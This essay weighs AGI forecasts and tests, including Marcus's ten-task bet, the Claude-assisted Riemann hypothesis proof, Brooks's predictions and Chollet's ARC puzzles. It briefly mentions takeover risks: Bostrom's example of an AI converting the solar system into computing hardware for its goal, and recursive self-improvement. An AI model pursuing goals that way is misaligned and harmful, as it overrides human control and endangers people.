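Almost nobody can write a Pulitzer-caliber book, which is one of the ten tasks. A reader who commented on the bet thought the books, screenplays and discoveries verged on superintelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* raised the same objection in September 2026. Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts because he had helped develop a definition of AGI that requires AI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and then turned to the ten tasks.

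The charge of moving the goalposts is unfair in one respect, because Marcus published the ten tasks in 2024 and did not make them harder when AI improved. He and Brundage also acknowledged that four of the tasks push the limits of the most proficient humans, while four others might be expected of ordinary adults. Roytburg (2026) later blurred this distinction in the Fortune article *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, using the list to illustrate what a well-educated adult can do and giving an Oscar-caliber screenplay as an example. The economist Basil Halperin told her that by that standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", but most well-educated adults would not meet it either.

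Including the harder tasks is reasonable if human-level AI means matching people across the full range of cognitive work, since some people do write great novels. An AI that could do everything except first-rate creative work would then fall short. But no individual could do eight of the ten tasks, so a single system that did would be more versatile than any person, even if it was no better than the best person at any one of them.

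Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be "strong evidence" that AI had become general. They did not say that failure would show the opposite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI had a 30% chance of passing eight tasks by the end of 2027 if human-level AI had arrived and a 1% chance if it hadn't. Passing would multiply the odds that human-level AI had arrived by 30, while failing would multiply them by about 0.7 (0.70/0.99), a much smaller change. So if Marcus wins because AI can't write a prize-worthy screenplay, people should change their minds very little, though they should change them more if he wins because it can't follow an ordinary film.

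The harder tasks are also difficult to judge. In 2012 the Pulitzer board gave no prize for fiction, although its jury had nominated three books. Scientists often wait decades for a Nobel, partly because it takes time to see which discoveries matter, but the panel will have to decide within months.

### Marcus's count of the tasks

In a review of his 2025 predictions, Marcus wrote that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of the ten tasks. The range from zero to four shows how much the count depends on how judges interpret words like "reliably". The outside review of 2025 predictions reached the same conclusion about the tasks. Marcus also counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for the year as correct, and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

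Marcus returned to the list on September 3, 2026, after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared the start of an "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra. He said the model looked impressive and felt vindicated that it built explicit symbolic models of the games it played, as he had long said AI would need to do. But he didn't think success on ARC-AGI was proof of AGI. He expected the model to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have trouble with open-ended work in the real world. As far as he knew, he wrote, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He called the post very tentative and said skeptics had not had early access to the model. A few days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said AGI had arrived. Forrester reports that Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

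Marcus was right that Huang had defined nothing. His own statement about the ten tasks is harder to assess, because the judges are supposed to consider what is feasible, but hardly anyone has tried to run the tests. If nobody has given a system a dozen new novels and graded its answers, then no system has succeeded, but that is little evidence about whether one could. It is also hard to believe that the models of September 2026 would have failed all ten.

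### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how closely the prime numbers follow a simple pattern. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives an informal version. It treats each whole number x above 1 as having an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, and adds up these chances to estimate how many primes there are up to n. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is never off by much more than √n.

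For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion. The estimate is off by about 38,000, which is less than the square root of a trillion, one million. Mathematicians had checked many such cases, but a proof has to cover every n. AI had already proved a weaker version, which limits the error to roughly n^(7/8). According to Aaronson, that version had most of the consequences for number theory.

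Alpöge released the proof as Lean code before there was a conventional paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed a day later that several proof-checking programs accepted every step. People still have to work out the ideas in the proof. An Italian mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has also drafted a proof of more than 900 pages without AI, but it isn't finished.

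Marcus called the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and said that as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. If AGI had arrived, he argued, nobody would have needed Alpöge. He pointed out that the proof also relied on Lean and on mathlib, which hundreds or even thousands of people had built over years, and that medicine and business have nothing comparable. He likened the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a remarkable feat of brute force that turned out to have few other uses.

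Alpöge's own letter gives a more even account of who did what. He had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and he chose the full-scale setting in which to try them. Then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One difficulty was that an older argument for a related problem depends on multiplicity, which is roughly how many times over a function equals zero at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart. Ideas from the simplified version led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations, and Claude suggested the chain's length. Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

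Marcus is right that a human supplied the direction, and this matters for the bet, which requires "little or no human involvement" in a discovery. It is weaker evidence against human-level AI, because mathematicians also guide one another, and a graduate student doesn't lack general intelligence because a supervisor suggested the approach. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker still, because IBM built Deep Blue to play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and runs experiments. Marcus's best objection is about checking. A model can use Lean to check immediately whether a step in a proof is valid, but no program can do the same for a business plan.

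Eliezer Yudkowsky drew almost the opposite lesson. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his full statement, in which he called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared news of the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Such uranium is well below weapons grade, but the same process might soon produce something deadly.

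The historical part of this claim is doubtful. Yudkowsky gave no examples, and Williams's precedent is of a different kind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis and which turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. He was showing how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster, not saying that a proof would warn of danger, and the catastrophe in his story doesn't depend on the AI finding one. Neither Etzioni's four canaries nor Marcus's lists include the hypothesis. It was the best-known problem that people wondered whether AI could solve, and some of them may have called it a warning sign, but Yudkowsky's "most often named" is not well supported.

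His statistical argument doesn't depend on the history. When AI solves a few famous problems out of hundreds, those may just be the ones that suit it, in which case the successes exaggerate its general ability. That concern doesn't apply to a problem that was already the most famous of all. The date also surprised people. Forecasters on Metaculus had been expecting a proof in about 2035, though Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI's help.

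Marcus and Yudkowsky agree more than their tone suggests, since both think AI is strongest where it can check its answers. Marcus takes this as a limit on the technology, whereas Yudkowsky worries that improving AI is itself a task with checkable answers. The evidence from inside Anthropic favors Yudkowsky on this narrower question, because METR found the company's models improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. That finding doesn't show that the same methods will work for tasks that are hard to specify, and Williams thought AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

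### The bet Daniel Litt conceded

Litt, the mathematician who had questioned the bet's test for proofs, lost a wager of his own. He studies number theory and algebraic geometry at the University of Toronto. In March 2025 he mocked AI hype on social media, and the discussion led to a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* (2026) gives the terms. Litt would pay $750 if, by 2030, AI could write number theory papers on its own that he judged as good as those published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025. Otherwise Besiroglu would pay him $250. At those odds Litt breaks even if AI has a 25% chance of succeeding. He thought AI would probably be involved in such a paper by then, but was quite unlikely to produce one by itself.

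Litt conceded in early August 2026, less than 18 months into a bet that was meant to last about five years. OpenAI had just announced ten new mathematical results from an AI model. The results did not meet the bet's terms, as Litt acknowledged, but he expected AI to meet them very soon.

In 2025 he had noticed that the models already knew far more mathematics than any person but weren't doing good research, so he concluded that they lacked some necessary abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and others turned out to be unnecessary because the models could make up for them with superhuman skills. He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but by his account the models' best work covered only "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

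Litt conceded early because his forecast had changed. Marcus has no such reason to concede, since his deadline is a year away and he still expects to win. Litt had also made an assumption about research mathematics similar to that of the Winograd schemas' creators, who thought a machine must solve a problem the way people do. This made him too confident that AI would fail, and it would have led him to read too much into a success. An AI that passes one of Marcus's ten tasks may likewise lack the abilities that would help a person with the other nine.

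## Rodney Brooks's child-level abilities and François Chollet's puzzles

Several of Marcus's ten tasks are beyond almost every adult, but Brooks, the roboticist who dismissed worries about malevolent AI in 2014, chose abilities that small children have. Chollet, who wrote the widely used deep-learning software Keras, built puzzles to measure how efficiently a machine learns something new.

### What a child can do

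In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* (2018), Brooks set AI researchers four goals, each tied to a child of a certain age:

- **The object recognition of a two-year-old.** The child knows a chair when she sees one, even if its shape and material are new to her, and can judge whether a rock would make a good seat. After seeing one toy giraffe or one drawing, she can recognize giraffes for life.
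- **The language understanding of a four-year-old.** The child takes turns in a conversation, can tell which person a speaker is addressing, copes with unfamiliar accents, and follows hypotheticals and nonsense talk.
- **The manual dexterity of a six-year-old.** The child ties shoelaces, turns on faucets, eats with chopsticks and safely picks up a cat.
- **The social understanding of an eight-year-old.** The child can explain what other people believe and want, even when their beliefs are false.

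Brooks deliberately set no test for these abilities. He thought the Turing test had degenerated into tournaments that "pretty dumb chat bots" won, and that any new contest would invite people to game the rules. He wanted informed people to judge an AI system after spending a long time with it and with children of the right age. They would judge its competence, which he distinguished from performance on a particular task. For example, someone who can name the dogs in a set of photographs can usually say which one looks angry, but a program trained to name them may not be able to.

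*Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* describes two jobs that Brooks considered better tests than Turing's. One is a robot that looks after an aging man at home for ten or twenty years, and the other is a planner that designs a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever built one. He thought the four abilities were crucial for both jobs, but that achieving all four would take AI only "a small part of the way" to human-level intelligence. If he was right, the four abilities would be very early warning signs.

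AI has made the most progress on language and social understanding. Brooks illustrated social understanding with the false-belief task, in which a child watches someone see a toy elephant in box A and then leave the room. The experimenter moves the elephant to box B, and the child has to predict that the person will look in box A. The psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of written tasks like this, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had shown that an earlier model failed after trivial changes, such as making the container transparent, which is what one would expect from performance without competence. Newer models fail this way much less often. But Brooks's idea of social understanding also included noticing what people around you are trying to do and helping without being asked, and most AI systems never see the people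 they work for.

Language models handle hypotheticals, nonsense and unfinished sentences in writing better than any four-year-old. But Brooks was describing speech, where machines are still less convincing than in text. Following several people talking in a kitchen is also harder than following one person talking into a phone.

Models that accept images can identify a strange chair or pick out a rock to sit on. They can also learn to recognize an unfamiliar object from a single picture during a conversation, but they don't remember it for life as a child does. Whether they meet Brooks's standard for this ability is therefore arguable.

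### Robot hands

Dexterity is the ability furthest from a child's level. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks points out that a computer-controlled arm was already stacking blocks in 1961. The most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s and has two fingers that move together and apart. One German company sells more than a thousand varieties of it. Nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Suction cups have improved a lot, partly because companies now choose plastic packaging that the cups can lift without tearing.

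Companies such as Figure and Tesla hope to train humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands. Brooks argues that videos are the wrong data because they show where the fingers are but not what they feel. People grip harder when an object is heavy, slippery or off balance, as The Robot Report explains, and they need touch to do it. Brooks grants that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labeling and language, but he says engineers first put the data into a suitable form in each case. Speech recognizers, for example, typically start with sound that software has divided into frequency bands. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports his conclusion that humanoid projects lack the "rich touch and force sensing" they need.

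Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at the robotics company Robust.AI, drew up fifteen challenges that an eight-year-old could do. In one, the robot must hang up a dress shirt that has a sleeve inside out, and in another it must clean peanut butter off its own hand. Holson guessed from videos that robots could place their hands to within one to three centimeters, which is precise enough to fold towels. The startup Physical Intelligence reported in late 2025 that its robots, which have two-finger grippers, had completed several of the challenges, including washing a greasy pan. This counts against Brooks's view that such training would not make progress soon, although the company had first collected demonstrations of each task. Brooks's standard requires a robot to do these things in a new place with objects it has never encountered.

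Better hands are also on sale. The Sharpa Wave hand has 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and more than 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, according to Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?*. Robots still need software that can make use of all those signals. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He has an interest in this prediction, since his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why they should fund it if humanoids are about to take over. But he seems to be right about the present, since no robot has a six-year-old's general dexterity, in tests or in use.

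This is weaker evidence about human-level AI than it seems. A person who loses both hands is no less intelligent, and a machine could match people at every kind of cognitive work without being able to tie a shoe. Brooks would object that intelligence must be grounded in perception and action, which was a common view in 2018. But he now acknowledges being surprised that language models became fluent without such grounding.

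### Brooks's scorecards

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a long list of predictions, with dates attached, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He was reacting to what *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022) calls "an immense amount of hype". He promised to score the predictions every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In his list, "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by 2028, and "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050.

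He was far more pessimistic about human-level AI itself. Eighteen experts gave dates for a book by Martin Ford, and their average was 2099. Brooks said 2200, and later wished he had said 2300. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), he argued that human-level AI could certainly drive a car, so it cannot arrive before cars can drive themselves:

date of human-level AI ≥ date of human-level driving

Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to be integrated onto roads over 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that human-level AI must be at least that far off. A reader pointed out that Urmson also expected small deployments within five years, so the 30 to 50 years might be how long the cars would take to spread. Brooks replied that the cars in those early deployments could drive only in some places. If human-level AI has to be able to drive, Brooks is right that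 it can't arrive before driverless cars, but this doesn't help predict when AI will be able to do everything else.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) concludes that Brooks's 2018 predictions "held up pretty well", though he had been "a little too optimistic". In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026, he scored seven more of them ahead of time. He counted six as correct and said he had been too optimistic about the seventh, that short tourist flights into space would run more than once a week by 2026. Two of the six were that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028, and that robots able to carry a package from a van to inside the front door would also come no earlier than 2028. He knew of no solid demonstration of even one of the elder-care tasks,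 and no plausible demonstration of the delivery robot.

A third prediction was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. Brooks expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and didn't see how it could increase that fivefold in a year. Waymo had reached 14 by September, but 50 by the end of 2027 still looks unlikely.

In nearly all the errors Brooks admits, he expected something too soon. He predicted that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that kept track of long-term context and didn't fall into repetitive patterns. In January 2024 he gave ChatGPT credit for half of this. Two years later he wrote "I was too optimistic", because language models still needed some kind of lasting memory of events. He also thought funders would pay for basic research on elder-care robots as populations aged, and that people would reach Mars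 sooner than he now expects.

But most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than" (NET), so only an early arrival can refute them. A NET 2028 prediction is correct whether the thing happens in 2029 or never. The clearest candidate for an early arrival is driverless taxis that take passengers wherever they like within part of a major city, which Brooks had predicted for NET 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, but he didn't count it as a miss because remote staff sometimes help the cars. He created a category for such cases, which he calls "hemming and hawing", and says he wants to claim accuracy for them. Yet he decided to count cars with remote help for his 50-city prediction, where doing so didn't result in a miss.

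Brooks was also generous to himself about language models. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, based on work that researchers had already published. In the 2026 scorecard, he asks whether he saw language models coming and answers "No and yes", because the key paper dates from 2017 and the models became famous in 2023. But language models are a form of deep learning, so they don't really fit the prediction.

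His comments after they arrived have held up less well. In January 2023 he wrote that they "may find a niche" but were not a foundation for general intelligence, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023). The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted his warning a year later that an AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might come soon. No such winter came, and by 2026 he was praising AI coding assistants as real progress, though in a "narrow use field".

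*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, sets out the view behind most of Brooks's forecasts, which is that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid demonstrations, software typically takes another twenty or more to spread, and reshaping the economy takes over fifty. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think "this time is different". His record supports him on machines that have to work in the physical world. But most of these time scales are about how technology spreads, and a company could have human-level AI in its data centers long before the economy had changed much.

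### Chollet on intelligence

In November 2017, while at Google, Chollet published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. An intelligence explosion would occur if an AI could design a slightly better AI, which could then design a still better one, and so on at increasing speed. Chollet had three main objections to this idea.

First, he thought all intelligence is specialized. A human brain is good at the problems of human life, and he doubted that a brain in a jar would be good at anything. Second, most of what people can do depends on language, tools, books and other people, so a more powerful brain would gain little without a better civilization around it. Third, self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Science produces instruments and methods that speed up science, yet by his account progress has been roughly steady while the number of scientists has grown exponentially.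 The remaining problems get harder, and coordinating more researchers takes more effort.

Yudkowsky replied that human intelligence evolved on the savanna and still got people to the moon, so it can't be very specialized. Chollet's third objection, about diminishing returns, has held up better. Cotra calculated that AI researchers at Anthropic had to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress. But the pace did roughly double, and AI probably did much of the work.

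In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed a definition. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is:

intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

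The difficulty of generalizing is how far a task differs from what the system has practiced. If two systems reach the same standard in an unfamiliar game, one after fifty rounds of practice and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. AlphaGo was superb at Go, but it scores poorly because it had played millions of games.

### How an ARC puzzle works

The same paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of colored grids. The player sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid, getting every square right. The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the ideas of objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers should not help much.

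In one of the public puzzles, a 3-by-3 grid becomes a 9-by-9 grid. Here is one of the examples, with # for a colored square and a dot for a black one:

```
. # #        . . .  . # #  . # #
# # #        . . .  # # #  # # #
. # #        . . .  . # #  . # #

             . # #  . # #  . # #
             # # #  # # #  # # #
             . # #  . # #  . # #

             . . .  . # #  . # #
             . . .  # # #  # # #
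             . . .  . # #  . # #
```

The large grid consists of nine blocks, one for each square of the small grid. Seven of the blocks are copies of the small grid and two are blank. The blank ones are at the top left and bottom left, where the small grid has its black squares. So the rule seems to be to replace each colored square with a copy of the whole grid and each black square with a blank block. "Leave the two left corners blank" would also fit this example, but the other examples rule it out. The player then gets a new grid and has to produce the answer on the right:

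```
# . #        # . #  . . .  # . #
# . #        # . #  . . .  # . #
# # .        # # .  . . .  # # .

             # . #  . . .  # . #
             # . #  . . .  # . #
             # # .  . . .  # # .

             # . #  # . #  . . .
             # . #  # . #  . . .
             # # .  # # .  . . .
```

The new grid has six colored squares, so the answer has 6 × 6 = 36 colored squares. Most people see the rule within a minute. A program has to find it among an enormous number of possible rules, using only a few examples.

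### Three versions

| Version | Released | Early AI scores | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% in a 2020 contest | OpenAI's o3, 87.5%, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Low single digits | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%, September 2026 |

For years, making language models bigger hardly improved their scores on Chollet's puzzles. GPT-4.5 got only about 10% on the first version, while people consistently got above 95%, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. Chollet took this as evidence that the models had memorized skills and lacked general intelligence. In 2024 he said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing so much of the field into language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the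 day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reprinted the remark a month after Astra's release, but it poorly reflects his later views.

Chollet changed his mind because of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 75.7% on the first version of his puzzles within the official computing limit and 87.5% with far more computing. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough because o3 could adapt to tasks it hadn't seen before. In August 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five.

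The second version has the same format but harder rules, often several that interact. AI systems beat it in eleven months. Narrow methods can also solve some of its puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solves 13% of the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. A low score may therefore mean little, but nobody has come close to 85% with such a program.

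ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games, as Willison notes. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

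### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one suited to OpenAI's models. The two set-ups used the same games but differed in how much the model could remember.

Before each action, Astra can reason privately about the game. The standard set-up discards this reasoning afterwards, so the model keeps only any notes it wrote. The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning from one action to the next and summarizes the history when it gets too long.

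OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol had to figure out each game again at every turn and lost access to its oldest actions as the record grew. With both problems fixed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a common set-up without any company's special settings makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

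Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and its 62.7% run about $26,000, so it didn't need more computing to get the higher score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW also warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol had used the standard set-up. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still huge.

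The higher figure is the better guide to what Astra can do, because people remember why they made their last move and OpenAI normally lets its models keep their reasoning. The lower figure measures how well a model manages with only its own notes, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do. Even that figure may be better than an ordinary person's. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, but Astra's score comes from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

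With its reasoning kept, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. By the measure closest to Chollet's definition, Astra learned the games more efficiently than people.

But that measure counts only the experience a player gets during the game. Astra had also trained on far more text than anyone could read, and OpenAI may have trained it on similar games. People bring years of experience too, but much less of it. Astra is also much less energy-efficient. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game.

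### Goalposts or a measuring tool

Chollet has replaced two tests that AI has beaten, and ARC Prize is considering what should come after the third. A critic could say that he changes the standard whenever AI meets it. He could answer that the tests measure the gap between AI and people, so each one has to target what AI still can't do.

Chollet's statements before models beat each test mostly support the second reading. In his 2019 paper, he called ARC a work in progress and listed its weaknesses. In June 2024 he said that a model scoring about 80% within a year would quite possibly mean AI was on track for AGI, although he would rather see one trained only on core knowledge. About two weeks before o3's result, ARC Prize described a planned second version and noted that entries in the 2020 contest had together already solved about half of the hidden puzzles. It showed the first games of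 the third version in July 2025, when the best score on the second was about 16%.

On the day OpenAI announced o3's score, Chollet wrote that passing the test did not amount to AGI. He guessed that o3 would get less than 30% on the second version, and the model that OpenAI eventually released got about 3%. He also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

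So Chollet has changed his tests much more than his standard, and he revised his forecast when the evidence went against him. The critics have a point about how the test is presented. It was originally called ARC, and the organizers added "AGI" to the name in 2024, which encourages people to treat a top score as proof. When ARC Prize launched the third version, it warned that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning after Astra's result. It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and real life often has neither.

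Chollet's stopping rule would make a poor warning sign, because by the time nobody can find a gap between human and AI abilities, human-level AI is already here. How long each version of his puzzles lasted is a more useful sign. The first lasted five years, the second eleven months, and the third about six months. Some of this speedup is because companies now compete for high scores and presumably train for them. But Chollet said language models couldn't learn unfamiliar tasks from little experience, so their rapid progress at doing so is better evidence that human-level AI is near than a win at Go.

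ARC Prize says its next tests may cover open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and the improved version does the same. Few people could pass a test of either. By Chollet's rule, AGI hasn't arrived as long as ARC Prize can still find puzzles that ordinary people solve easily and AI can't. If it turns to the new tests because it can't find any such puzzles, AGI has arrived by that rule, and requiring more would change the standard after AI had met it.

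## What Etzioni has said since 2020

Etzioni doesn't seem to have said publicly that any of his canaries has fallen, though he has talked about AI for many hours on podcasts, where a passing remark is easy to miss. Nor does he seem to have reviewed his list in print, as Brooks does with his predictions every January. But he has changed his mind about several of the facts behind the list.

### Déjà vu over GPT-3

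In October 2020, eight months after the article, Stanford HAI asked Etzioni what he thought of GPT-3. "It's déjà vu all over again," he said. In his roughly 30 years in the field, he explained, researchers had always been excited about some mechanism and had expected too much of it. When he was an undergraduate it was explanation-based learning, and at another time it was expert systems, which follow rules that programmers collect from specialists. His oldest example was the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems from a famous book on the foundations of mathematics. People had thought that if a machine could do that, human-level AI must be close.

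He was also suspicious because GPT-3's method was so simple. He didn't think predicting the next word, even over a huge amount of text, amounted to reading or understanding it.

Every earlier wave of excitement had ended in disappointment, which was a good reason for caution. Etchemendy, whose own field is theorem proving, pointed out that progress there had stalled because the problems very quickly became too difficult. Language models didn't stall in the same way. Developers made them larger and trained them further, producing systems such as Claude, which helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Models could learn more than the simplicity of their training task suggested.

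In the same interview, Etzioni said that the canaries "haven't yet fallen", and he did not change their thresholds or his conclusion. He added that he wasn't suggesting people should be "completely complacent". He wanted more research on language and on cooperation between people and machines. He also demonstrated a drawing game in which his institute's program got Etchemendy to guess the phrase "smell the coffee".

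He seems to have held the same conclusion in June 2021, when he was a guest on TDS's *The case against (worrying about) existential risk from AI*. The host had invited him as a skeptic to answer the worry that even a slight mismatch between a very capable AI's goals and people's goals could be disastrous.

A year later he wrote *AI's progress isn't the same as creating human intelligence in machines* for MIT Technology Review. The page *Oren Etzioni* on AI2's website dates it to June 28, 2022, three months before he stepped down as the institute's chief executive. The article distinguishes the scientific quest to build human intelligence from the work of modeling large amounts of data, where most of the recent success had come. This is roughly his earlier point about GPT-3 in more general terms. If the two are separate, even spectacular progress in modeling data is weak evidence of when human-level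 AI will arrive.

Etzioni's list of selected works at the University of Washington includes both this article and the one on the canaries. The list has nothing published after 2022, so it shows only that he still stood by the canary article that year.

### The surprise of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the 2022 article. In February 2023, Etzioni discussed his criteria for human-level AI, and the signs he was looking for that it was close, on the World of DaaS podcast, in *Unlocking AI's Potential* (2023). If he has revised the canaries in an interview or talk, he most likely did so there. The podcast's description suggests that he was still waiting for at least some of his signs.

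The following month, more than 1,000 technology executives, researchers and scholars called for a six-month pause in work on advanced AI. In May, a second group signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No known evidence shows that Etzioni signed or commented on either document.

Issues' *Call for Pause on Advancing AI Systems* (2023) paired the pause letter with a 2017 article he wrote with his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, but the pairing was the magazine's idea. The article proposed supervising AI in tiers, as organizations supervise people. Some AI systems would do the work, and others, called AI Guardians, would "keep operational AI systems in line". So Etzioni had favored some precautions years before he named any canaries. He objected to planning around a distant superintelligence, but not to supervising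 existing AI.

At the end of the year, GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, asked him about the past twelve months. "The biggest surprise is that AI used to be narrow," he said. Developers had needed to start from scratch for each new application, he explained, but now there were general tools. He compared these to the "love child" of a search engine, which people can ask about anything, and the "somewhat limited but very real intelligence" of AI systems. He didn't think anyone in the field had anticipated how quickly and dramatically the change would come, although "we all knew that it was coming".

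That last remark is hard to reconcile with his view in October 2020, when he treated GPT-3 as the latest in a line of overrated ideas. He may have meant only that researchers expected AI to matter eventually.

The rest of the answer undermines a main premise of his 2020 article, that people build each AI system separately for one task. He gave this as the reason AlphaGo's victory didn't worry him. When a single tool can do many tasks, it is harder to credit its successes to engineers who prepared it for each one. An AI doctor built on a general model would therefore be a more serious warning than the one he had in mind in 2020.

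In the highlights GeekWire published, Etzioni also said he expected people to use AI about ten times a day in 2024 and worried that a few companies would control it. He was "terrified" of what AI-generated misinformation could do to the coming US election.

### A tool, not a being

In September 2024, on a podcast from the Israeli venture capital firm Aleph, Etzioni gave his fullest account of what had changed. He said he had always believed that people could build human-level AI, and that the open questions were how long it would take and what form it would have. The technology and the timelines had changed, he said, but "my fundamental beliefs have not changed". He called AI "a tool, not a being", and gave the examples that ChatGPT does nothing until someone types the next question and that a self-driving car doesn't drive to the gym when its owner wants to go for ice cream.

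Etzioni offered no new date. In 2020 he had given two reasons not to fear superintelligence: it was far away, and intelligence is different from autonomy. By 2024 he relied almost entirely on the second, which is a problem for the canaries because they only measure how far away human-level AI is. If a machine is safe because it is a tool, it is safe however capable it gets, and no canary could show that danger was near. He hadn't gone that far in 2020, when he wanted off switches and red lines in place before human-level AI arrived.

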